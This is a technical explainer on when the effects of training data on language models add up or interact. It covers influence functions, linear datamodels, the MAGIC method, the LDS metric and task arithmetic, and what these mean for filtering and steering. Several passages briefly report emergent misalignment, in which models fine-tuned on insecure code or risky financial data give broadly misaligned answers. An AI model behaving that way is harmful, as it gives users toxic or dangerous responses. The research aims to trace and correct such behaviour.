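# When the effects of training data add up, when they interact, and what this means for alignment tools

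## What it means for training effects to add up

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and so indirectly on the training text. Training effects are additive if the joint effect of several pieces of that text equals the sum of their separate effects. Many methods for explaining and correcting AI models assume that training effects are at least approximately additive, and how well these methods work depends partly on how good the approximation is.

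At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. Training goes through the data in small batches and, with each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining does this on a very large, general collection of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

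The direct way to measure the effect of some training data is to retrain the model without it, change nothing else, and compare the two models. Doing this for every document in a large language model's training data would take too much computation, but it is feasible with small models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark. They then looked for a simple formula, called a datamodel, that would predict a classifier's output from which pictures it was trained on.

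### Behaviour as a function of the training data

We can divide the training data into d groups, where a group is a single example, a document or a whole source. For any selection S of groups, we can train a model on S and measure one thing about it, such as its loss on a certain passage or the share of its answers that show some behaviour. We call the result v(S). Two runs on the same data rarely give identical models, because the starting weights and the shuffling differ, so v(S) is best read as an average over runs. The notation leaves out the order in which the data arrive.

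Let z<sub>i</sub> be 1 if S contains group i and 0 if it does not. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that every such function has exactly one expansion of the form

$$v = c_0 + \sum_i c_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} z_i z_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk} z_i z_j z_k + \cdots$$

Here c<sub>0</sub> is the value with none of the groups present, and c<sub>i</sub> is what group i adds on its own. The coefficient c<sub>12</sub> is the part of the joint effect of groups 1 and 2 that remains after subtracting both separate effects:

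$$c_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

This remainder is the interaction. Effects are additive on the chosen measure when every coefficient on two or more groups is zero. A linear datamodel keeps only c<sub>0</sub> and the single-group terms.

The expansion has 2<sup>d</sup> coefficients, one for each possible selection, so it can reproduce any set of outcomes and is not a theory of training. With 24 groups, there are 16.8 million coefficients. Experiments are needed to find which of them are large enough to matter.

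Interactions can be positive or negative. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned two facts, and each group supplies one of them. Then v = z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, and the groups are complementary because neither has any effect alone. If instead both groups supply the same fact, v = z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, and the groups are redundant because their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Near-duplicate documents are the obvious real example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of both cases for classifiers, in which two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because differently labeled examples together show where the boundary between the classes is.

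The separate effects above are measured by adding each group to a model that has neither. An analyst may instead start from the full data and remove one group at a time. In the redundant case, removing either group alone changes nothing, so the two scores sum to 0, yet removing both groups takes v from 1 to 0. The scores from adding sum to 2, although the joint effect is again 1. For any pair of groups, the error from summing the adding scores and the error from summing the removal scores have the same size, |c<sub>12</sub>|, and opposite signs. A claim that summed scores overstate or understate the effect of similar examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the scores came from adding or removing.

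### Percentages and log-odds

The size and even the sign of an interaction also depend on the scale of the measurement. Take an undesirable behaviour and two groups of fine-tuning data, A and B, with these invented results:

| Groups in the fine-tuning data | Answers showing the behaviour | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | −3.89 |
| A only | 10% | −2.20 |
| B only | 12% | −1.99 |
| A and B | 43% | −0.28 |

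In percentages, A adds 8 points to the 2% baseline and B adds 10, so additivity predicts 20% with both. The actual figure is 43%, an interaction of 23 points, so the two groups look strongly complementary.

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, A adds 1.69 and B adds 1.90. The prediction for both is −3.89 + 1.69 + 1.90 = −0.30, or 43%, so almost no interaction is left. A third analyst, using ratios and the same four numbers as the other two, would note that A multiplies the rate by 5 and B by 6, predict 60%, and conclude that the groups are redundant.

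Medical statisticians have long known this. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction between two treatments by the same difference as c<sub>12</sub>, give the counterparts for risk ratios and odds ratios, and point out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. This holds only if both treatments have some effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the rule more carefully: if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. In the example, if A and B together had produced 20%, the percentages would have added exactly, but there would have been a redundancy of 1.09 in log-odds.

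Some interactions survive a change of scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that a nonlinear transformation can remove only interactions in which the effects keep their direction. If A alone and B alone each raise the rate of a behaviour from 2% to 10%, but the two together leave it at 2%, no order-preserving rescaling will make the effects add.

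There are decent reasons to measure model behaviour in log-odds, or something like it, because percentages are limited to between 0 and 100. If the rate is 10% with neither group, 60% with A and 70% with B, adding the two effects gives an impossible 120% with both. Ilyas and colleagues ran into the same problem with image classifiers. Over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures were classified correctly by all their models or by none, so a right-or-wrong score had no variation to explain for those pictures. They instead predicted the logit of the correct class minus the highest wrong logit, which for two classes is exactly the log-odds. Of the four outputs they compared, only this one had noise from run to run that looked normally distributed, which suits an ordinary linear fit. The test is only a heuristic, as they acknowledge.

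For language models, the best evidence about the scale on which effects add comes from interventions on a finished model, with no training involved. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They varied the number of persona-matching examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations while it runs. A formula that adds the two contributions in log-odds predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The same formula gives an S-shaped curve in probability, so adding one unit of log-odds raises a behaviour that starts at 2% to 5%, and one that starts at 40% to 64%.

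The surprise in the example can still do harm, because what matters to users is how often the behaviour occurs. A developer who had tested A and B separately and shipped both would find it in 43% of answers. Log-odds are also hard to estimate at low rates, where they matter most for safety work. If a test of 100 answers happens to include one or four bad answers instead of two, the estimate moves by about 0.7.

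### Curved doses

Effects can also fail to add up when only one ingredient is present. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment called the sham combination, which splits one unit of a single chemical into two doses, A (0.4 units) and B (0.6 units), and treats them as separate ingredients. The chemical's effect grows faster than its dose. If the effect is the square of the dose, A alone gives 0.16 and B alone gives 0.36, which sum to 0.52, while the full unit gives 1. By the formula for c<sub>12</sub>, the chemical has interacted with itself. Epidemiologists who use additive risks as their standard accept that conclusion, but toxicologists mostly find it absurd and attribute the result to the shape of the dose–response curve.

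The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose a thousand bad examples are split at random into two halves, and the behaviour appears only after several hundred examples. Each half alone does little and the whole does a lot, so c<sub>12</sub> is large even though the halves are interchangeable. The large value reflects a threshold in the amount of one kind of data. For ingredients that act alike, Howard and Webster describe a different baseline called concentration addition, which converts A into the equivalent amount of B, adds the amounts, and reads the effect off B's curve. This requires runs at several doses of each ingredient, which a comparison of four models (neither, A, B, both) does not supply.

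Bigelow and colleagues' formula shows that one of the two failures can occur without the other. It contains no product of prompt examples and steering strength, so they do not interact in log-odds. But the contribution of N examples is proportional to N raised to a power smaller than one, not to N itself, so the hundredth example adds less than the tenth.

The same distinction matters when combining weight updates. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) add two fine-tuning updates to a model at a grid of strengths. For each pair of strengths, they predict the combined model's logits by adding the logits measured with each update alone and subtracting those of the original model. Because they measure each update alone at every strength, a nonlinear response to one update doesn't count as interference if the two act separately. But the prediction still adds the two effects,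 so merging an update with a copy of itself would register as an interaction wherever the logits change nonlinearly with the update's strength. Merging two heavily overlapping updates is close to that case.

### Where researchers add effects

Additivity comes in at three places: the training data, the weights and the activations.

In the data, additivity supports filtering, which means removing the worst-scoring examples and retraining, in the expectation that the behaviour will fall by roughly the sum of their scores. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies filtering to pretraining, down to single tokens. Training data attribution, which traces a behaviour to its sources, needs additivity whenever someone totals the scores of a group. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe the practical need as finding which training data drive particular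 behaviours, especially unintended ones. Many attribution tools use influence functions, which estimate how an output would shift if one example counted slightly more. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the usual procedure of scoring examples one by one and taking the top of the list ignores every interaction between them. Adding corrective data relies on the good examples having much the same effect whether or not the bad ones are present.

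In the weights, the unit of addition is the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Developers subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour, or add several to merge skills. In both cases, they rely on each vector keeping its effect when combined with others.

Steering a model's activations relies on a direction having the same effect whatever else has changed in the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether steering could repair a model misaligned by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector taken from the model before fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, but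 it undid less than half of the harm.

That damage is a case of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a mere loss of willingness to refuse. In the original experiment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models gave toxic answers to unrelated questions. They saw no such effect when the code was secure or was presented as teaching material.

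### Three views

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can rely on additivity. Some think it is a good approximation in the settings where people use it. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, whose predictions for new random halves of the training data correlated with the real outputs at above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also write that there is "very little justification" for expecting a linear formula to work, so the support is empirical, and it comes from image classifiers.

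Another view is that interactions are real and often large, but regular enough to model. Heo and colleagues stress that the additivity of influence functions comes from a first-order approximation, not from retraining itself. They add back a term for each pair of examples. Heidari and colleagues allow interactions among many groups at once, provided the coefficients follow a compact pattern.

The remaining view is that some broad behaviours have no separable causes among the examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored the fine-tuning examples of a small open model for how much they contributed to habits such as presenting both sides of a question. They then removed the top tenth and retrained. For most habits this worked no better than removing a random tenth, though refusal was the main exception. They suspect that the model already had an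 assistant persona from earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning data bring it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar case for emergent misalignment and reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains makes the misalignment worse.

Even on this last view, the expansion of v exists for every behaviour; the view is about its coefficients. If nearly any slice of the data is enough to bring out a behaviour, removing a small group of examples changes almost nothing, and a perfectly accurate score for that group would be close to zero. Better modelling of interactions could predict this correctly and still leave a developer with no short list of examples to delete.

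## The case for summing the influence of single examples

An influence function uses calculus to estimate, from a single training run, how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example. A group's score is, by construction, the sum of its members' scores. In some neural networks, these sums now almost perfectly predict the effects of deleting small random groups of examples. This is the best argument that additivity is a good approximation where people use it.

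### Deriving the influence function

Give each training example an importance w<sub>i</sub>, a number that multiplies its loss ℓ<sub>i</sub> during training. In ordinary training every importance is 1, and setting one to 0 removes the example. Suppose that training finds the model weights θ with the lowest total loss, and that there is only one such minimum. There, the total loss has zero slope in every direction:

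$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0$$

Now change the importance of one example, j, very slightly. The minimum moves, but the slope is still zero at the new minimum. Differentiating the condition with respect to w<sub>j</sub> gives the rate at which the weights move:

$$\nabla \ell_j + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift large in directions where the loss is flat and small in directions where the rest of the data constrain the weights.

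Let f(θ) be the output of interest, such as the loss on one test question. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇f<sup>⊤</sup>H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ<sub>j</sub> as w<sub>j</sub> rises. Removing the example lowers w<sub>j</sub> by 1, which flips the sign. For a group G, the predicted change is

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_{j \in G} \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_j$$

Additivity comes from two first-order approximations. The first assumes that the model's weights keep changing at their initial rate as w goes from 1 to 0, so it uses the Hessian of the full dataset throughout, even though removing a group changes the Hessian. The second treats f as a linear function of the model's weights.

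A toy model shows both errors. Let θ be a single number and let the loss on an example with value x be ½(θ − x)², so that training returns the average of the data. If 20 of 100 examples have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, then θ is 0.20 and H is 100. For removing one of the 1s, the formula gives a change of −0.0080, and the true change is −0.0081. For removing all 20, the scores sum to −0.16, but the true change is −0.20, because only zeros remain. The sum is too small because the formula uses an H of 100, while removing the 20 examples lowers H to 80. If the output is θ² instead of θ, the second approximation adds its own error, and the formula predicts a change of −0.064 when the true change is −0.04.

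### Groups of examples in simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how large these errors get on real data. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets that included spam filtering and hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. They grouped similar examples, such as those that shared a feature value or had the largest scores for the same test example, to make the approximation as inaccurate as they could.

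The predicted effects were often far off, and mostly too small, as in the toy model. But they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, between 0.89 and 0.99. An analyst could have relied on the scores to identify the group with the largest effect, but not to estimate the size of that effect.

Most of the error came from the Hessian. When Koh and colleagues recomputed it without the removed group, the predictions came close to the actual effects on most of their datasets. However, this correction requires a new calculation for every group, and the prediction for a group is no longer the sum of its examples' influences. Koh and colleagues also proved that a version of the good ranking holds in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, but they constructed counterexamples for more general ones. They therefore observed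 the correlation on the datasets they tried, but could not fully explain it or guarantee it in general.

The derivation fits language models much less well. Their loss has no single minimum, training usually stops before reaching any minimum, and the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10<sup>18</sup> entries. Researchers developed approximations feasible at this scale, including EK-FAC and TRAK, but the resulting scores often predicted the results of retraining poorly. Interactions between examples seemed a plausible reason.

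### Linear datamodels and the LDS

Ilyas and colleagues fit their datamodels by ordinary regression, which requires no Hessian. Each of the 300,000 classifiers supplies one data point, consisting of the training pictures it was trained on and its margin on a given test picture (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one). The regression finds a coefficient for each of the 50,000 training pictures, with a penalty that sets most of the small ones to zero. The same classifiers can be used for every test picture, so only the regression has to be repeated. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 classifiers a day on a machine with eight GPUs, so the whole set takes about a week.

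A datamodel's coefficient differs slightly from an influence score, because the coefficient is a picture's average effect across random halves of the data and the score is a slope at the full dataset. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted datamodels to random subsets of other sizes, and found that each size was better at predicting the effects of some kinds of removal and worse at others.

The correlation of more than 0.99 between predicted and actual margins slightly overstates how accurate the predictions are, because it pools all the test pictures, and some are easier than others whatever the training data. But the linear relationship also held for the individual pictures that Ilyas and colleagues plotted separately. In a harder test, they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures from the full dataset, including those most similar to the test picture and those with the most extreme coefficients.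 These groups were very different from the random halves used for the fit. Predicted and actual changes still had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite pictures.

The coefficients were also useful for filtering. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen using the coefficients, or 0.4% of the data, made classifiers get the test picture wrong. Rosser and Lee had far less success when they removed the top tenth of the data behind a language model's habits. But a habit is much broader than recognising one photograph of a shark, and plausibly depends on far more examples.

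Researchers usually compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share of examples.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the loss on a test example.
3. Predict each of these losses by summing scores.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average it over test examples.

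A score of 1 means that the sums put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 is chance.

The LDS ignores errors of scale. A more serious limitation is that random deletions rarely remove related examples together. If the answer to a test question depends on 20 near-duplicate documents, a random 1% deletion removes two or more of them less than 2% of the time, so a method could get an excellent LDS without being tested on the removal of all 20. Gunn (2026) makes the same criticism in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. He argues that what he calls the additivity assumption may hold well for random deletions but badly in the worst case, and that removing many closely related examples is one of the most important uses. He adds that more computation cannot reduce the error, and proposes using higher-order derivatives instead.

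### Exact influence in neural networks

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. Training is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, so the final output is a function of the importances w, and a computer can differentiate it. The method works backwards through the run, starting with the sensitivity of the output to the final weights. At each training step, it computes how much the output would change if each example in that batch had counted slightly more. It then converts the sensitivity to the weights after the step into a sensitivity to the weights before it. Adding up the changes computed for an example across all steps gives its exact influence, without inverting a Hessian. For each test example, this takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model.

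The method also requires fixed random seeds. No attribution method can predict the random differences between runs from the data, so earlier work aimed to predict the average model. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fixed every random choice, which makes perfect prediction possible in principle, and asked how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was dropped, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. When Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, was fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were close to the true ones in absolute size as well as in rank.

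Like the methods it beat, MAGIC predicts the effect of any deletion by summing single-example scores. If interactions had held the earlier methods to 0.25, no sum could have reached 0.96. So the earlier methods failed on small random deletions mostly because they estimated the single-example scores poorly. Some of the gap may be due to the fixed seeds, which suit a method designed to predict one run.

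Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that methods that trace influence through a training run gave bad estimates partly because they assumed plain gradient descent. Most developers instead train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. The true effect here was that of leaving one example out of one training step, so interactions between removed examples cannot explain the error.

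After this correction, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps still to come. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the corrected correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher, so even the effect of a single example can be hard to extrapolate.

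MAGIC's accuracy falls as the dropped share rises to 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since the derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the full dataset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports new runs of MAGIC with smaller shares removed. These are not an independent replication, because Andrew Ilyas is an author of both papers. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, it was above 0.99 at both shares. A likely reason for the difference is that a short fine-tuning run changes the model less than training from scratch does, although the two experiments also differ in their data, architectures and optimizers.

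### Smooth training and long runs

An exact derivative is useful only if it helps predict the effect of larger changes. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small increase in an example's importance should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training routines do not have this property. The output can jump up and down as the importance varies, and the slope at w = 1 then doesn't help predict what happens at w = 0. In such cases, they write, no additive method can predict well.

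The proposed remedy is to change the training. Developers can often find a smooth variant of a training routine, though this can take work. A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as a fixed starting point, which leaves the data from those steps without scores. The near-perfect results therefore come from runs designed to be predictable. A developer can plan for this in advance, but an outside auditor who receives a finished model can't change how it was trained.

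Long training runs are a further obstacle. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on an equal mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and used MAGIC to see which passages taught the models to add and then multiply. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to more than 50 orders of magnitude, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but they were inaccurate, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Over windows of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

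The scores for individual passages also held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same passages had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use scores from one run to clean the data for the next. Patterns across types of data were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful passages, and this pattern recurred from run to run.

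In one of their results, an analyst who added up the scores would have concluded that the worked examples hardly mattered. The scores averaged close to zero because the helpful and harmful examples nearly cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. This is not a strict test of additivity, because the scores covered 100 steps and the deletion lasted for eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems.

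### Why a straight line can fit at all

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses almost no facts about neural networks to explain why linear datamodels fit well.

Suppose that each training example enters the training set independently with probability p. They rewrite the expansion of v after subtracting from each z<sub>i</sub> its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes all the terms uncorrelated. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the square of the constant term, B<sub>1</sub> the sum of the squared coefficients on single examples, B<sub>2</sub> the same sum for pairs, and so on. These quantities add up to the average squared output. The best linear datamodel captures B<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>1</sub> exactly, so its mean squared error, or residual, is

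$$B_2 + B_3 + B_4 + \cdots$$

which is the combined weight of all the interactions. A good linear fit is therefore direct evidence that interactions are small, at least for random training sets of that size.

The next step is to bound this residual through noise stability, which is the similarity of a model's outputs on overlapping training sets. Draw one training set at random. To make a second, keep each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ and draw it afresh otherwise. The average product of the two outputs is B<sub>0</sub> + B<sub>1</sub>ρ + B<sub>2</sub>ρ² + …, so the interaction terms shrink by a factor of at least ρ². Let h be this average product divided by the average squared output, and let R be the residual divided by the same quantity. Then h is at most (1 − R) + Rρ², and rearranging gives

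$$R \le \frac{1-h}{1-\rho^2}$$

If two mostly different training sets lead to nearly the same output, h is close to 1 and interactions can account for only a small share of the total. With ρ = 0.05 and h = 0.9, that share is at most about 10%. Saunshi and colleagues argue that we should expect high stability when there is plenty of data, because the outputs of a model that generalises well should not depend much on exactly which examples it saw.

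Almost half of the 1,000 test examples had an estimated R below 0.1. The fit was worst near the decision boundary, where models trained on different subsets are, on average, neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

This is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks, because the total includes the constant term. Suppose the margin on a picture averages 5 and varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared output is 26, so even if all the variation came from interactions, R would be 1/26, or about 0.04. Near the decision boundary, the average is close to zero, so the constant can no longer make a poor fit look good. Part of the pattern that Saunshi and colleagues found therefore follows from arithmetic alone. Attribution would be most useful near the boundary, because small changes in the data can alter an answer there. The tests in which Ilyas and colleagues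 removed chosen groups are more convincing, because the datamodel has to predict changes.

Saunshi and colleagues also suggest that datamodels may fit so well partly because they predict margins, which behave like log-odds, and not probabilities.

### Cheaper scores and smaller models

Computing exact influence for many test examples takes a lot of computation, because each one needs its own backward pass through training. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by scoring weighted mixtures of test examples and estimating the individual scores from the results. They used 100 backward passes for 500 test examples, a fifth of what exact influence needs. With 1% of the data removed, their better method for predicting deletions had an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the short stories, about half the accuracy of exact influence.

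For pretraining, where the datasets are far larger, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, base their method on a formal assumption of additivity. They divide the training data into many overlapping random subsets. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment, computed from a fixed model's activations, that improves the model's predictions on that subset and leaves other predictions alone. To explain the model's output on a new passage, they measure how much each adjustment changes the loss. They then solve for scores for single examples that add up to these changes, also assuming that only a few examples matter.

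Across four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18, the best of the methods compared. The next best method scored 0.14 to 0.16 at the three sizes where it was feasible to run. These scores are still low, and we cannot tell from them whether the cause is bad estimation or real interactions. STRIDE's internal consistency does not settle this either, because its training includes a penalty that pushes the effects of the adjustments to add up, whether or not the effects of real training would. Dagli and colleagues expect that the additivity assumption may fail under extreme shifts in the data or when a model memorises.

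The obvious check is to retrain, which is practical only for small models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well small models' losses predict those of larger ones. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and compared their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computation than models with 760 million, but their losses explained 99% of the variation in the larger models' losses on web text (C4) and common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag). Small models' losses could be predictive even when the models were no more accurate than random guessing. The share of variation explained fell to 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the smallest models were also unreliable predictors on TriviaQA, a trivia test.

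These comparisons swap one whole dataset for another, so they do not test whether effects add. They do support measuring the effect of a data source, or of two sources together, on a small model first. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to score individual training pictures, then used the scores to predict the losses of a large classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with classifiers 1,000 times smaller. But the scores came from TRAK, and an LDS of 0.21 is already low, so there was little accuracy to lose. More exact scores might transfer less well, since the passage rankings of Lee and colleagues did not carry over from one seed to another.

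## The case for adding fine-tuning updates as weight differences

Scoring single examples requires access to the training data, and the most accurate scores also require a repeatable training run. Task arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting the weight differences called task vectors, needs neither. A developer can work with models that someone has already fine-tuned, provided they all started from the same weights, θ<sub>0</sub>. Merging the task vectors τ<sub>A</sub> and τ<sub>B</sub>, from fine-tuning on datasets A and B, gives the weights

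$$\theta_0 + \alpha\,(\tau_A + \tau_B)$$

Developers choose the scaling factor α by trying several values on held-out data, and the best value is usually below 1.

### The original results

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, using CLIP, a family of image models trained on captioned pictures. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels, so it can take on a new task without a new output layer. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, then merged the resulting task vectors. They measured normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. Merging two task vectors gave an average normalised accuracy of 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight gave 91.2%.

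Subtracting a task vector from the largest CLIP model lowered its average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy as much, but lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%.

In the experiment closest to alignment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model and classified 1,000 outputs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

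| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10<sup>10</sup> |

Fine-tuning on the toxic comments had raised the rate of toxic outputs by 52 points, from 4.8% to 57%, whereas subtracting the vector could lower the original rate by at most 4.8 points. In log-odds, the changes were +3.3 for adding the vector and −1.8 for subtracting it. These changes are still not strictly comparable, because the scaling factor for the subtraction was tuned separately.

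### Task vectors as sums of gradients

Adding task vectors approximates training on both datasets at once. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves this for plain gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Let g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> be the gradients of the average loss on A and on B at the starting weights, and let η be the learning rate. After one step, the task vectors are τ<sub>A</sub> = −ηg<sub>A</sub> and τ<sub>B</sub> = −ηg<sub>B</sub>. Their sum, −η(g<sub>A</sub> + g<sub>B</sub>), is exactly the step that training on the combined loss would take.

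The second step starts from a new place, where the gradient is different. To first order, the gradient on A there is g<sub>A</sub> − ηH<sub>A</sub>g<sub>A</sub>, where H<sub>A</sub> is the Hessian of A's loss. Two steps on A, and two steps on both datasets together, therefore give

$$\tau_A \approx -2\eta\, g_A + \eta^2 H_A g_A$$

$$\tau_{AB} \approx -2\eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 (H_A + H_B)(g_A + g_B)$$

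Subtracting the separate updates from the joint one leaves the term that task arithmetic drops:

$$\tau_{AB} - \tau_A - \tau_B \approx \eta^2\,(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)$$

Zhou and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, but the expansion gives a plus. The term is an interaction in the weights, with the same form as c<sub>12</sub>. The product H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub> describes how a step on B changes the gradient on A. Over k steps, the main term grows in proportion to k and the dropped term in proportion to k(k − 1)/2, so the relative error depends on roughly the learning rate η times k. Lowering the learning rate does not help if the number of steps rises in proportion.

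Suppose the model has a single weight, starting at 0, and both datasets have the loss ½(θ − 1)². With η = 0.1, two steps on either dataset move the weight to 0.19, so the two updates sum to 0.38, while joint training reaches 0.36. The formula gives the difference of −0.02 exactly. If training runs to the end, each task vector is 1 and their sum is 2, twice as far as joint training goes. A scaling factor of ½ corrects this. If B's loss instead depends on a different weight from A's, H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub> is zero and the sum is exact however long training lasts.

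Curvature also explains the last row of the table. To first order, subtracting a task vector is the same edit as training to raise the loss. But when the loss curves upwards, gradients shrink as the loss falls and grow as it rises. Fine-tuning slows as it approaches a minimum, which limits the length of the task vector, and subtracting the vector moves the model the same distance in the opposite direction. Training to raise the loss has no such limit, and it destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

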